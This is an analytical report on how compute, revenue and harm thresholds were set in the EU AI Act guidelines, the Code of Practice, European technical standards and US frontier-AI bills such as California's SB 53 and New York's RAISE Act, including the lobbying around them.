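### The 10^23 threshold

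The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and performs a wide range of tasks competently. A recital adds that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on "a large amount of data", should qualify, but it doesn't specify how much data counts as large. Whoever sets that amount decides which developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

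The AI Office published a first interpretation on 22 April 2025 and gave the public a month to comment. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) proposed to presume that a model able to generate text or images was general-purpose if its training took more than 10^22 operations. The final guidelines raised the threshold to 10^23. They also replaced the presumption with an "indicative criterion", so a model above the threshold falls outside the rules if it can do only a narrow job, such as transcribing speech or playing chess.

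The formula for training compute shows what changed. For a model with a billion parameters:

10^22 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 trillion tokens

10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 17 trillion tokens

The Commission had in effect raised the standard for "a large amount of data" tenfold. At Jack Clark's 2024 prices, the cost of chip time for a model at the threshold rose from about $7,000 to about $70,000.

The Commission explains in a footnote why it raised the threshold from 10^22 operations. The AI Office had based that figure on four existing models of roughly a billion parameters, which took between 3 × 10^21 and 1.2 × 10^23 operations to train. The Commission later decided that some of the smaller models were unrepresentative because academic groups or research non-profits had trained them purely for research. It dropped the two smallest and added six others, all above the new threshold. The two it kept were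 close to that threshold, at about 7.5 × 10^22 and 10^23.

This reasoning is partly circular. The Commission left out non-commercial models because it didn't want to regulate them, then used the remaining models to decide which ones to regulate. Leaving them out is defensible, since there is little reason to target a university with a $10,000 model, but the Commission presents this policy choice as a measurement. Outsiders would also find the measurement hard to check, because the Commission gives each model's size and either its number of training tokens or its chip-hours, but not its name.

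Few of those who commented seem to have wanted this change. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a lobby for banks and investors, told the Commission in *Commission Guidelines to Clarify the Scope of the General-purpose AI Rules* (2025) that 10^22 was a reasonable threshold, but objected to using compute as the only test. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called the threshold arbitrary and asked for a test of capabilities instead in a press release (BSA, 2025). FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research institute, argued that capable models could already fall below a compute threshold and that outsiders often lack the figures to calculate a model's compute.

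Small developers whose models were trained with between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP benefited most. The largest AI companies gained little because they train far above both values. Authors and publishers were the most likely to lose out, because developers of the exempted models no longer need a copyright policy or a public summary of their training data.

### One third of what?

Many companies adapt a model that someone else has trained. The Act doesn't specify when such a company becomes a "provider", the Act's term for the party responsible for a model. Both versions of the guidelines set the cutoff at one third, but each uses a third of a different quantity.

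In April the AI Office proposed that a company modifying a general-purpose model would count as a provider if the modification used more than a third of the relevant compute threshold, whatever the size of the original model. That came to about 3 × 10^21 operations for general-purpose models and about 3 × 10^24 for those with systemic risk. In July the Commission changed the rule to a third of the compute used to train the original model.

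The final rule raises the threshold sharply for big models. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train. Under the draft, a company could have become its provider after using about $2,300 of chip time. Under the final rule, the company would need to use 2.1 × 10^24 operations, which cost about $1.5 million. For Llama 3.1 405B, which is above 10^25, the threshold rises about fourfold, from 3.3 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

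The Commission's technical argument for the new rule is that training on a given amount of new data takes more compute when a model has more parameters. A fixed threshold would therefore treat the same modification more strictly on a large model than on a small one. This is a good reason for a relative rule, but it doesn't explain why the fraction should be a third. The Commission says only that it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly, and admits that few modifications are currently that large.

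AFME also got much of what it wanted from the new rule. It had asked the Commission to treat fine-tuning as an ordinary part of using a model, and a bank that adapts a large chatbot to its own documents will now almost never reach the threshold. BSA, too, had wanted to exclude minor adaptations, such as making a model filter emails. Neither group seems to have proposed the formula that the Commission adopted.

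A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original model's compute must use a threshold of a third of 10^25 if the model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 otherwise. These thresholds are usually lower than the normal rule would give, so a developer that keeps its compute secret can make the threshold stricter for customers who modify its model.

Even specialists could miss the change. In August 2025 the law firm Orrick published a table comparing the draft with the final text. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes the draft rule as a third of the original model's compute and concludes that the "same threshold applies". The draft said "a third of the training compute threshold for the original model", which was easy to misread. If lawyers comparing the two texts can overlook a change of several hundredfold, the public and most politicians probably didn't notice it.

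### Microsoft's requests

Microsoft's requests are unusually easy to follow because German law requires lobbyists to file their statements in a public register, the Lobbyregister. A paper there, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, names no author, but the Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) identifies it as a submission by Microsoft's German subsidiary. Microsoft sent it to Germany's economy ministry on 23 June 2025, a month after the public consultation closed and a week before the Commission presented a revised draft to the AI Board. This was a good time to brief a national government, though the timing may have been a coincidence.

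Microsoft accepted compute as an imperfect measure for now and asked for the option of a capability test. It also wanted the Commission to drop a rule about modifications that take a model past 10^25 operations. Under the draft, a company that added 2 × 10^23 operations to a model already at 9.9 × 10^24 would have taken on the full duties for systemic risk, if it knew or should have known the original total. Microsoft argued that the rule could burden a small company for a trivial change and discourage safety improvements.

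The final guidelines contain no such rule for modifiers, which leaves a small gap. A developer could train a model with just under 10^25 operations, and another company could then modify it using almost a third as much compute. The resulting model would have taken up to about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, but neither company would automatically face the heavier duties. A larger modification would make the second company a provider, and it would then have to count the first company's compute too. The Commission could still designate a model in this gap as posing systemic risk if it knew about the model.

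Microsoft had less success with synthetic data. It wanted developers to stop counting the compute used to generate such data, because they can't isolate the part that ends up in training. The Commission told developers to count all of it, including the compute used for discarded samples, unless the data is publicly available. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

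| Rule | April draft | July guidelines | What commenters had asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose threshold | 10^22 | 10^23 | AFME accepted 10^22, and BSA wanted a capability test |
| When a modifier becomes a provider | A third of the fixed threshold | A third of the original model's compute | AFME and BSA wanted to exclude routine adaptation |
| Modification that takes a model past 10^25 | Heavier duties for the modifier | No separate rule | Microsoft wanted the rule removed |
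| A developer's own later versions | Could count as new models | Always the same model if they share a main training run | AFME did not want fine-tuned models to count as new |
| Synthetic data | Counted, with reasonable estimates | Counted unless public | Microsoft wanted it left out |
| Accuracy of estimates | Approximations within 5 per cent presumed valid | Any method accurate to within 30 per cent | Microsoft wanted flexible methods |

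The 30 per cent margin matters near the threshold. A developer that honestly reports 7.7 × 10^24 operations could really have used 10^25.

The Commission's list of what developers may leave out is probably more important. It includes the compute used to train a "parent" model for distillation, which uses a large model's outputs to help train a smaller one. A company could train a parent with 10^26 operations, keep it for internal use, and sell a distilled model whose own total is below 10^25. The April draft had no such exemption, and neither Microsoft in its paper nor AFME in its response asked for one. There is a practical case for it, since one parent can be used to train many smaller models, and counting its compute each time would inflate every total. But the exemption makes the threshold a poorer guide to capability, because distillation is designed to give a small model some of the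 ability of a large one.

The outcome matched Microsoft's position on modifications but not on synthetic data or the capability test. This shows some influence at most and doesn't establish regulatory capture.

### The Code of Practice

While the AI Office worked on the guidelines, outside experts were writing a Code of Practice that explains how developers can meet their duties. The AI Office says more than 1,000 participants from industry, civil society, academia and elsewhere contributed to the Code. Developers don't have to sign it. The Commission checks signatories mainly against the Code, while developers who don't sign must justify their own methods and can expect more requests for information.

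The AI Office appointed thirteen chairs and vice-chairs in 2024 to do the drafting. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Markus Anderljung, who led the writing of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was a vice-chair, as was Rishi Bommasani, who later helped to lead the California report. The same few researchers appear in the history of several thresholds on two continents. Their expertise is an obvious reason to appoint them, but appointing the same people also brings their shared assumptions into each process.

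Companies that develop general-purpose models had their own workshops with the chairs, in addition to the plenary meetings for all participants. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, and the German group LobbyControl complained that this gave the companies privileged access. The Commission justified the workshops by saying that the Code was mainly meant for these companies. Drafters need to know what developers can carry out, but they could have learned it in meetings that the other participants could follow.

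The same two groups estimate that the industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying the EU institutions, up from €113 million in 2023, and has 890 full-time lobbyists, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. In the first half of 2025, technology companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the Parliament, and AI rules and the Code were frequent topics. These figures cover all digital policy, so they don't measure the lobbying on any one threshold.

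Successive drafts of the Code narrowed the list of risks that developers must assess. The first, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The third, in March 2025, made assessing it optional, but still required every signatory to consider cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The final Code appeared on 10 July. In *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025), the German digital association Bitkom welcomed it as simpler than the first drafts and closer to the wording of the law, but warned of difficult risk assessments and heavy paperwork.

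The third draft also contained a threshold based on test scores. A developer could skip much of the safety process for a "safely derived model", meaning one made from a model that had already been through it. Among other conditions, the new model had to score no higher than the original on every leading benchmark of general capability, within a negligible margin of error. Microsoft wanted to require this only in a majority of relevant categories. Benchmarks are noisy, so a harmless model could fail the stricter test by chance. But under Microsoft's version, a model could become much better at software engineering or acting autonomously and still qualify if it had not improved in most categories. The draft's separate ban on changes expected to increase capabilities would have prevented some of these cases. The choice between "all" and "a majority" could matter as much as a change in the compute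 threshold.

### Requests to raise 10^25

In its paper, Microsoft also asked the Commission to raise the threshold for systemic risk to 10^26, ideally before the duties began in August 2025. It argued that 10^25 now covered less capable models than the legislators had intended. *Call for evidence Digital Omnibus* (2025), an unsigned submission to the Commission, apparently from a large technology company, repeated the request that October. *Simplifying the EU’s Digital Rulebook*, a paper of German industry's demands, also called for revised thresholds for systemic risk, though its summary of the request gives no figure.

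The growing number of models lends these requests some support. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 publicly announced models above 10^25 by June 2025, up from a handful a year earlier. Jack Clark's prediction that the EU would regulate more companies than it expected was coming true.

DeepSeek gave the Commission a reason to lower the threshold instead. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, competed with leading American models after about 4 × 10^24 operations of training, less than half the threshold. In *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, an article that spring from the legal news service Out-Law, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that many models had probably passed the threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach the frontier with less compute. He thought the Commission should adjust the threshold over time and supplement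 it with capability tests. Out-Law noted that raising the threshold would suit the Commission's promise to cut red tape, whereas lowering it would acknowledge what DeepSeek had achieved.

To address both problems, the October submission proposed raising the threshold to 10^26 and adding a capability-based process for finding efficient models that perform as well as those above it. This is a more serious proposal than only raising the threshold, but if the Commission did that first, models between 10^25 and 10^26 would lose their automatic duties while officials were still working out the tests. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations, which suggests that the group would have included some leading models.

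The Commission had not granted the request by October 2025, when the submission still described 10^25 as the current threshold. In November, the Commission proposed an AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify the Act. The package would delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI and give the AI Office more supervisory powers, but it would leave Article 51 unchanged.

While the threshold stays at 10^25, growing training budgets push more models over it, and better training methods let others stay below it. The Commission can exempt models in the first group by accepting their providers' rebuttals, and it can designate models in the second. It can therefore adapt the rule without a delegated act. The Parliament and the Council get a chance to object to a delegated act, but not to decisions on individual models.

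## Who writes the numbers in technical standards?

The Commission itself interprets the AI Act's thresholds for the largest general-purpose models. For "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid, most of the detail comes from private standards bodies. The Act requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and any risk that remains after the provider has taken precautions must be "acceptable", but an engineer can't tell from these words how many errors are too many.

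Since 1985, EU legislators have written the "essential requirements" for products into law and left the technical details to standards, as the European Commission explained in a 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission asks a standards body for a standard, assesses the result and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one of these "harmonised standards" gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities treat its system as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers.

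Providers may ignore the standard, but then they have to defend their own methods. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) adds that companies can assess most high-risk systems in-house. In practice, these companies use the standard to judge their own compliance.

### How a committee makes a standard

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies from 34 countries, to write AI standards on ten subjects. The work went to their Joint Technical Committee 21, or JTC 21, which has five working groups. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts its size at more than 300 experts from over 20 countries. A standard normally goes through these steps:

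1. A national body, such as Germany's DIN or France's AFNOR, nominates experts to a working group. Companies usually join the national body first and pay its membership fee.
2. The working group writes a draft. A convenor runs the meetings and judges when there is consensus, and an editor looks after the text. Consensus means that no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial point, so it doesn't require unanimity.
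3. National experts comment on the working draft. They had four weeks for a 2024 draft on trustworthiness, according to StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024).
4. The draft goes to a public enquiry. National bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment, as Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, describes. Each first agrees on a position in its own "mirror committee".
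5. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text.
6. The Commission decides whether to cite the standard.

Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that "shall" marks a requirement in a standard and "should" only a recommendation, so an editor who changes "shall" to "should" removes a duty.

Many texts start in another committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which writes international AI standards. The American standards body ANSI runs its secretariat, according to the cover of a draft on testing neural networks from ISO/IEC (2025). National bodies vote here too, and a draft international standard passes if two thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. CEN and CENELEC have agreed to prioritise international standards that meet European needs, and most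 of the 11 AI documents they had published by June 2025 came from ISO/IEC, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 9* (2025). A company that edits the international text can therefore shape the European one before JTC 21 discusses it.

Outsiders can see little of this process. The CEN-CENELEC code of conduct forbids participants to reveal other participants' identities or employers, and working documents are supposed to stay inside the organisations. JTC 21's online platform shows which national body nominated an expert but not the expert's employer. The public can comment during the enquiry, though reading the draft may cost money. DIN charges at least €173.40 for the draft standard on risk management, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), whereas the British body, BSI, lets people read and comment on it online.

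Time is probably a bigger obstacle than fees. An expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access to the documents took nine months. An officer of one national AI committee said that about twenty people follow the work and "maximum five" write the standards.

### A risk standard without a risk level

The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, is meant to show providers how to meet the Act's requirement that remaining risks be acceptable. According to BSI, it requires providers to set objective criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". Providers therefore choose the levels themselves. For example, two makers of hiring software could set different limits on how often their systems wrongly reject a qualified applicant, and both could satisfy this part of the standard.

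Bisconti and Galisai argue that general standards should define the tests and the evidence, and leave the pass marks to standards for each sector. A general standard covers every sector, and a rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. A standard for medical triage, for instance, could fix the minimum share of sick patients that a system must detect. Bisconti takes part in standards work himself, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists him as a chair in JTC 21's work on transparency.

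The argument against a single number is convincing, but the remedy depends on somebody writing the sector standards. Until then, a provider can follow the process and still sell a harmful product. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could "tick all the boxes" on bias "and then the harm may still be there". Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair, also said that standards about process make it harder to enforce an outcome, and that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements.

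The draft seems to fall short of the Commission's checklist, under which a harmonised standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible and objectively verifiable. When officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems. The minutes are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which delegations or companies wanted a number in the risk standard and which opposed it.

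There is also a principled objection to letting the committee choose. *Standardised bias?*, a critique of the European standards bodies, says they face a dilemma. They arguably lack the legitimacy to settle questions of value themselves, but if they wait for people with opposing interests to agree, those questions may never be settled.

Some gaps have a more ordinary cause, a shortage of help. Davenport, who convenes one of the working groups, marks the planned section on measures of bias "help welcomed" in the slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, and invites people to seek nomination or send in papers. How to measure bias is one of the most disputed questions in the field.

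### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of members, so Corporate Europe Observatory made one. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people who were clearly described as involved in other people's posts, and checked sources such as conference profiles. Of the 143 people they found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had one representative, while Microsoft and IBM had four each.

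The list is incomplete and relies on self-reporting. The Commission told the researchers that more than 200 experts were involved. If there were exactly 200, the list would be missing 57, and the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere between 39 and 68 per cent, depending on who those 57 were. Consultants who sell advice on the AI Act have a good reason to advertise a seat on the committee, so they may be more likely than other members to report their role, though Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect such differences.

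The official replies conflict. In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and defended this as a natural feature of highly technical work. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The results are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform, and the Commission gave no response rate in its reply. The categories may explain part of the difference, since a self-employed consultant could count as an independent in one survey and as a consultancy in the other.

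Even an accurate count would not show who got their way. Votes belong to national bodies, so a company with offices in several countries can argue its case in several mirror committees. One expert recalled people from seven countries raising their hands to make similar points: "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager." Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, although a head of delegation must present the position its national committee agreed on.

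### A fight that the larger side lost

The clearest evidence about influence comes from a dispute over quality management, the internal procedures a provider uses to make sure its systems comply. SC 42 already had a standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, edited by a Microsoft employee who was also JTC 21's editor on the subject. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use the international standard in Europe.

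Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 is about organisations, whereas the AI Act is about products. The standard's concept of risk was also a problem, because it covers risk to the organisation, which could include its profits, while the Act's covers risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The expert from both committees feared that companies could have weighed risks to themselves against risks to people. JTC 21 eventually went through the text line by line and departed from it where necessary, and the Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for this part of the Act.

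The October 2025 draft of the European replacement, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), defines quality as meeting the regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. The companies therefore lost the argument over which text to use, despite their large presence and control of the editor's post. But the draft also defines quality objectives as measurable goals that the provider sets, so companies again choose the numbers themselves.

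### Paying for the other side

EU law recognises four groups that standard-setting tends to neglect, and the EU funds an organisation to represent each. The average yearly grants, which cover work on all products and not just AI, are:

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average EU grant a year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized companies | €1.65 million | Runs the working group on risk and quality management |
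| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

These organisations can join any working group, where their experts have the same rights as everyone else. They can't vote on the final text, and the formal opinion they can attach to a ballot doesn't affect the result. ETUC describes the right to give this opinion as "nice to have" with "limited teeth" in its part of CEN-CENELEC's slide presentation *Annex III Organizations* (2026). ETUC has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff to manage all its standards work, from hairdressers' gloves to wind turbines. Before joining a committee, it asks whether it can afford to stay for several years. Unlike a company, a trade union can't recover the cost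 by selling products that comply. The four organisations also have no automatic right to take part in ISO's committees, where many of the texts begin.

The evidence that consumer groups and unions change standards is suggestive but thin. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC contributed to the quality standard from the beginning and argued for clear requirements. The October draft has an annex on consulting affected people about their fundamental rights, and ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) describes a risk draft that explicitly considers vulnerable people. Consumer groups and unions would want these provisions, but an outsider can't tell whether they put them there without access to earlier drafts and minutes. The annex is also guidance rather than a requirement. In the ISO/IEC 42001 dispute, the critics had a powerful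 ally in the Commission, which could refuse to cite the standard.

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman and asked for the rules that apply to the Commission's own expert groups, including published affiliations and minutes. The Commission replied that the conflict-of-interest rules for those groups would exclude companies that make AI systems, and with them much of the expertise. That is a good reason to allow company experts, but it doesn't justify concealing who employs them. In November 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press for more openness (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

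### Late standards and later duties

The Commission first wanted the standards by April 2025 and later moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the high-risk duties were due to begin. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC allowed JTC 21 to skip the formal vote on a standard if the enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version of the standard. This would have made the enquiry much less useful to a small organisation that had missed the drafting.

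The standards were still not ready when the AI Omnibus postponed the duties, six days before they were due to start. The duties will now start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) lists the "delayed preparation of standards" among the reasons.

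The delay to the AI Act gave providers and users of high-risk systems more time. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the "breather". A Norwegian member of JTC 21 wrote in Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort* that clients were asking whether to cancel their training on the new rules. Job applicants and others whom these systems assess will wait longer for the Act's protection.

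Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected large companies of slowing the work on purpose, but nobody has shown that the delay was deliberate. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 did delay the work by more than a year, and some companies on the committee stood to gain from a delay. But companies also had a legitimate complaint about duties that would start before anyone had defined how to meet them. The subject is also hard because, as Bisconti and Galisai point out, the same model can give different answers to the same input, and small changes in test data can sharply lower its score.

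By December 2026 JTC 21 had finished one of the main standards for high-risk systems, EN 18286 on quality management. It has counted as a harmonised standard since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The German enquiry on the risk management standard closed on 11 November. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the planned publication date for the cybersecurity standard, and its *prEN 18229-1* gives May 2027 for the logging standard. Accuracy, which seems the most natural subject for a numerical threshold, is further behind. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German project on a separate accuracy standard started on 4 August 2026, two days after the high-risk duties were originally due to apply.

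### Consultation in the United States

The nearest American counterpart is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known until June 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute, writes voluntary guidance on testing models. In July 2024 the center published draft guidelines on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models, invited public comment, and issued a revised draft in January 2025. The usual respondents are AI developers, trade associations, universities and non-profits.

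Anyone can comment on NIST's drafts without a nomination or membership fee, and there is no ballot, so NIST's staff decide what to change. Following the guidance brings no presumption of conformity, so companies have less reason to fight over its exact wording. Responding to a long technical draft still takes specialists' time, and large developers can spare more of it than most other respondents.

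## How did American bills arrive at their figures for compute, revenue, deaths and damage?

American legislators kept the 10^26 figure from Biden's order in the main frontier AI bills of 2024 and 2025. They changed the money and casualty figures more often, and gradually removed officials' power to revise the threshold.

| Proposal | Compute | Cost or revenue | Harm | Who may revise the compute threshold |
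|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | 10^26 | More than $100 million to train the model | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | A state agency, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10^26 | More than $100 million to train the model | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage | The legislature |
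| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | 10^26 | More than $500 million in yearly revenue for the fullest duties | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed in 2025 | 10^26 | None | No figure, but a list of incident types | Congress, on a proposal from the Energy Secretary |
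| Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 | 10^25 | More than $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research | As in SB 53 | A federal agency would review it every year |

The $100 million threshold in the first two rows is nearly equivalent to the 10^26 threshold beside it, by Jack Clark's estimate of what that much compute cost. But a bill that requires both conditions exempts larger training runs as chips get cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a developer could use about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before spending $100 million. If the price halved, the developer could use about 2.9 × 10^26. The effective compute threshold would keep rising while the compute needed for a given capability fell.

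The figures for deaths and damage look like the result of bargaining. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, calls them a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted lower figures, and the industry, which wanted higher ones. The two kinds of figure are at least roughly consistent with each other. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million when it assesses safety rules, which makes 50 deaths equivalent to about $650 million of damage and 100 deaths to about $1.3 billion. But SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death, which makes its casualty figure much easier to reach.

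None of these figures specifies how likely the harm has to be. SB 53 applies to a "foreseeable and material risk". If a model had a one in 10,000 chance of contributing to a million deaths, the expected toll would be 100 deaths, but whether the law covered that risk would depend on how a court interpreted "material".

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of covered models to guard against critical harms, be able to shut a model down and, according to LegiPlex's summary, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The Attorney General could have demanded the unredacted audit report. OpenAI and several other large technology companies opposed the bill. Eight of California's members of Congress also opposed it, an unusual intervention in a state matter (Pho, 2026, *California's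 first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

In his veto message, Newsom argued that the bill, by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but substantially changed developers' duties. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the bill sets no specific standards for disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A crude threshold is easier to defend when exceeding it leads mainly to paperwork, so legislators had partly answered Newsom's objection while still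 using the same threshold. They also conceded his point about small models. The bill's findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), state that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

### What the expert report advised

Newsom had commissioned the California report after his veto, and its final version appeared in June 2025. Bommasani and colleagues sorted thresholds by what they measure: the developer, the cost of making the model, the model's capabilities, or its impact once in use, such as its number of commercial users. They thought general measures of the developer's size were usually a poor choice. They considered training compute the most attractive measure of cost but advised combining it with other measures for most purposes. They wanted lawmakers to choose measures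 that suit each rule's purpose, since a duty to report incidents and a duty to test before release may need different ones.

Wiener built SB 53 on this report, but the legislature departed from its advice on thresholds. The bill originally had no money threshold, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. In its analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added one of $100 million in yearly revenue to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. By September it was $500 million. Revenue is the kind of company measure the report had warned about, although combining it with compute makes it less crude. Companies that pass only the compute threshold still have to publish a brief report on each model.

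The second, less visible departure concerned who could update the definition of a large developer. The earlier version would have let the Attorney General do so from 2027, which MultiState thought would give that office "a ton of power". The final law only lets the Department of Technology recommend changes, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*. The California Governor's Office (2025) presented these yearly recommendations as a way to keep the law responsive. Bommasani and colleagues had asked for a stronger mechanism that could change both the threshold's value and the measure it uses as the technology developed.

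One argument for the weaker version is that elected legislators will have to debate any new threshold in public. But a legislature can easily do nothing, and the delay most benefits companies that can build strong models with little compute.

In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry. Legislators also dropped a requirement for outside audits and, as Winshell found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), narrowed which employees the law protects. The industry clearly got much of what it wanted, but that doesn't show which company, if any, asked for the $500 million figure or for the end of the Attorney General's power to revise.

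The bill also had support from outside the industry. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists a large service workers' union, the state's independent oversight commission and several groups worried about AI escaping control as supporters. Anthropic endorsed the bill that September, saying that it preferred federal rules but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them.

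### The charge of regulatory capture

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Clark described his fear of the technology his company builds. Clark called the attack perplexing and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, added that start-ups were among the company's most important customers and that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

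The revenue figure makes Sacks's claim about start-ups hard to sustain, because a company trying to burden them would have wanted a low threshold. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed transparency rules with a threshold of about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research and capital spending. California's final revenue threshold was five times as high, which exempted more small companies.

A narrower version of the charge is more plausible. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so a law requiring one placed little new burden on it and made its large competitors publish one too. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had such frameworks, and the public may well benefit from the rule. It would be capture only if Anthropic had helped to prevent a better rule.

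People also move between the companies and the groups that advise on these laws. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped to lead the California report and to write the Carnegie Endowment's guide *Trust but Verify*, has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the guide, has joined OpenAI. Another contributor, Michael Chen, now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports under SB 53. Two more have joined Coefficient Giving, the foundation that once funded RAND's AI work. These moves show how small this group of experts is, but they aren't evidence that anyone influenced the text, since all of them finished their work on the guide before changing jobs.

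### New York and Illinois

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed was stricter than SB 53 in some respects. It covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, whereas the European Commission's guidelines leave the parent model's compute out of a distilled model's total. The amended act, which became law in March 2026 according to Just Security, adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold, so large developers could use one measure of company size in both states. The act takes effect in January 2027.

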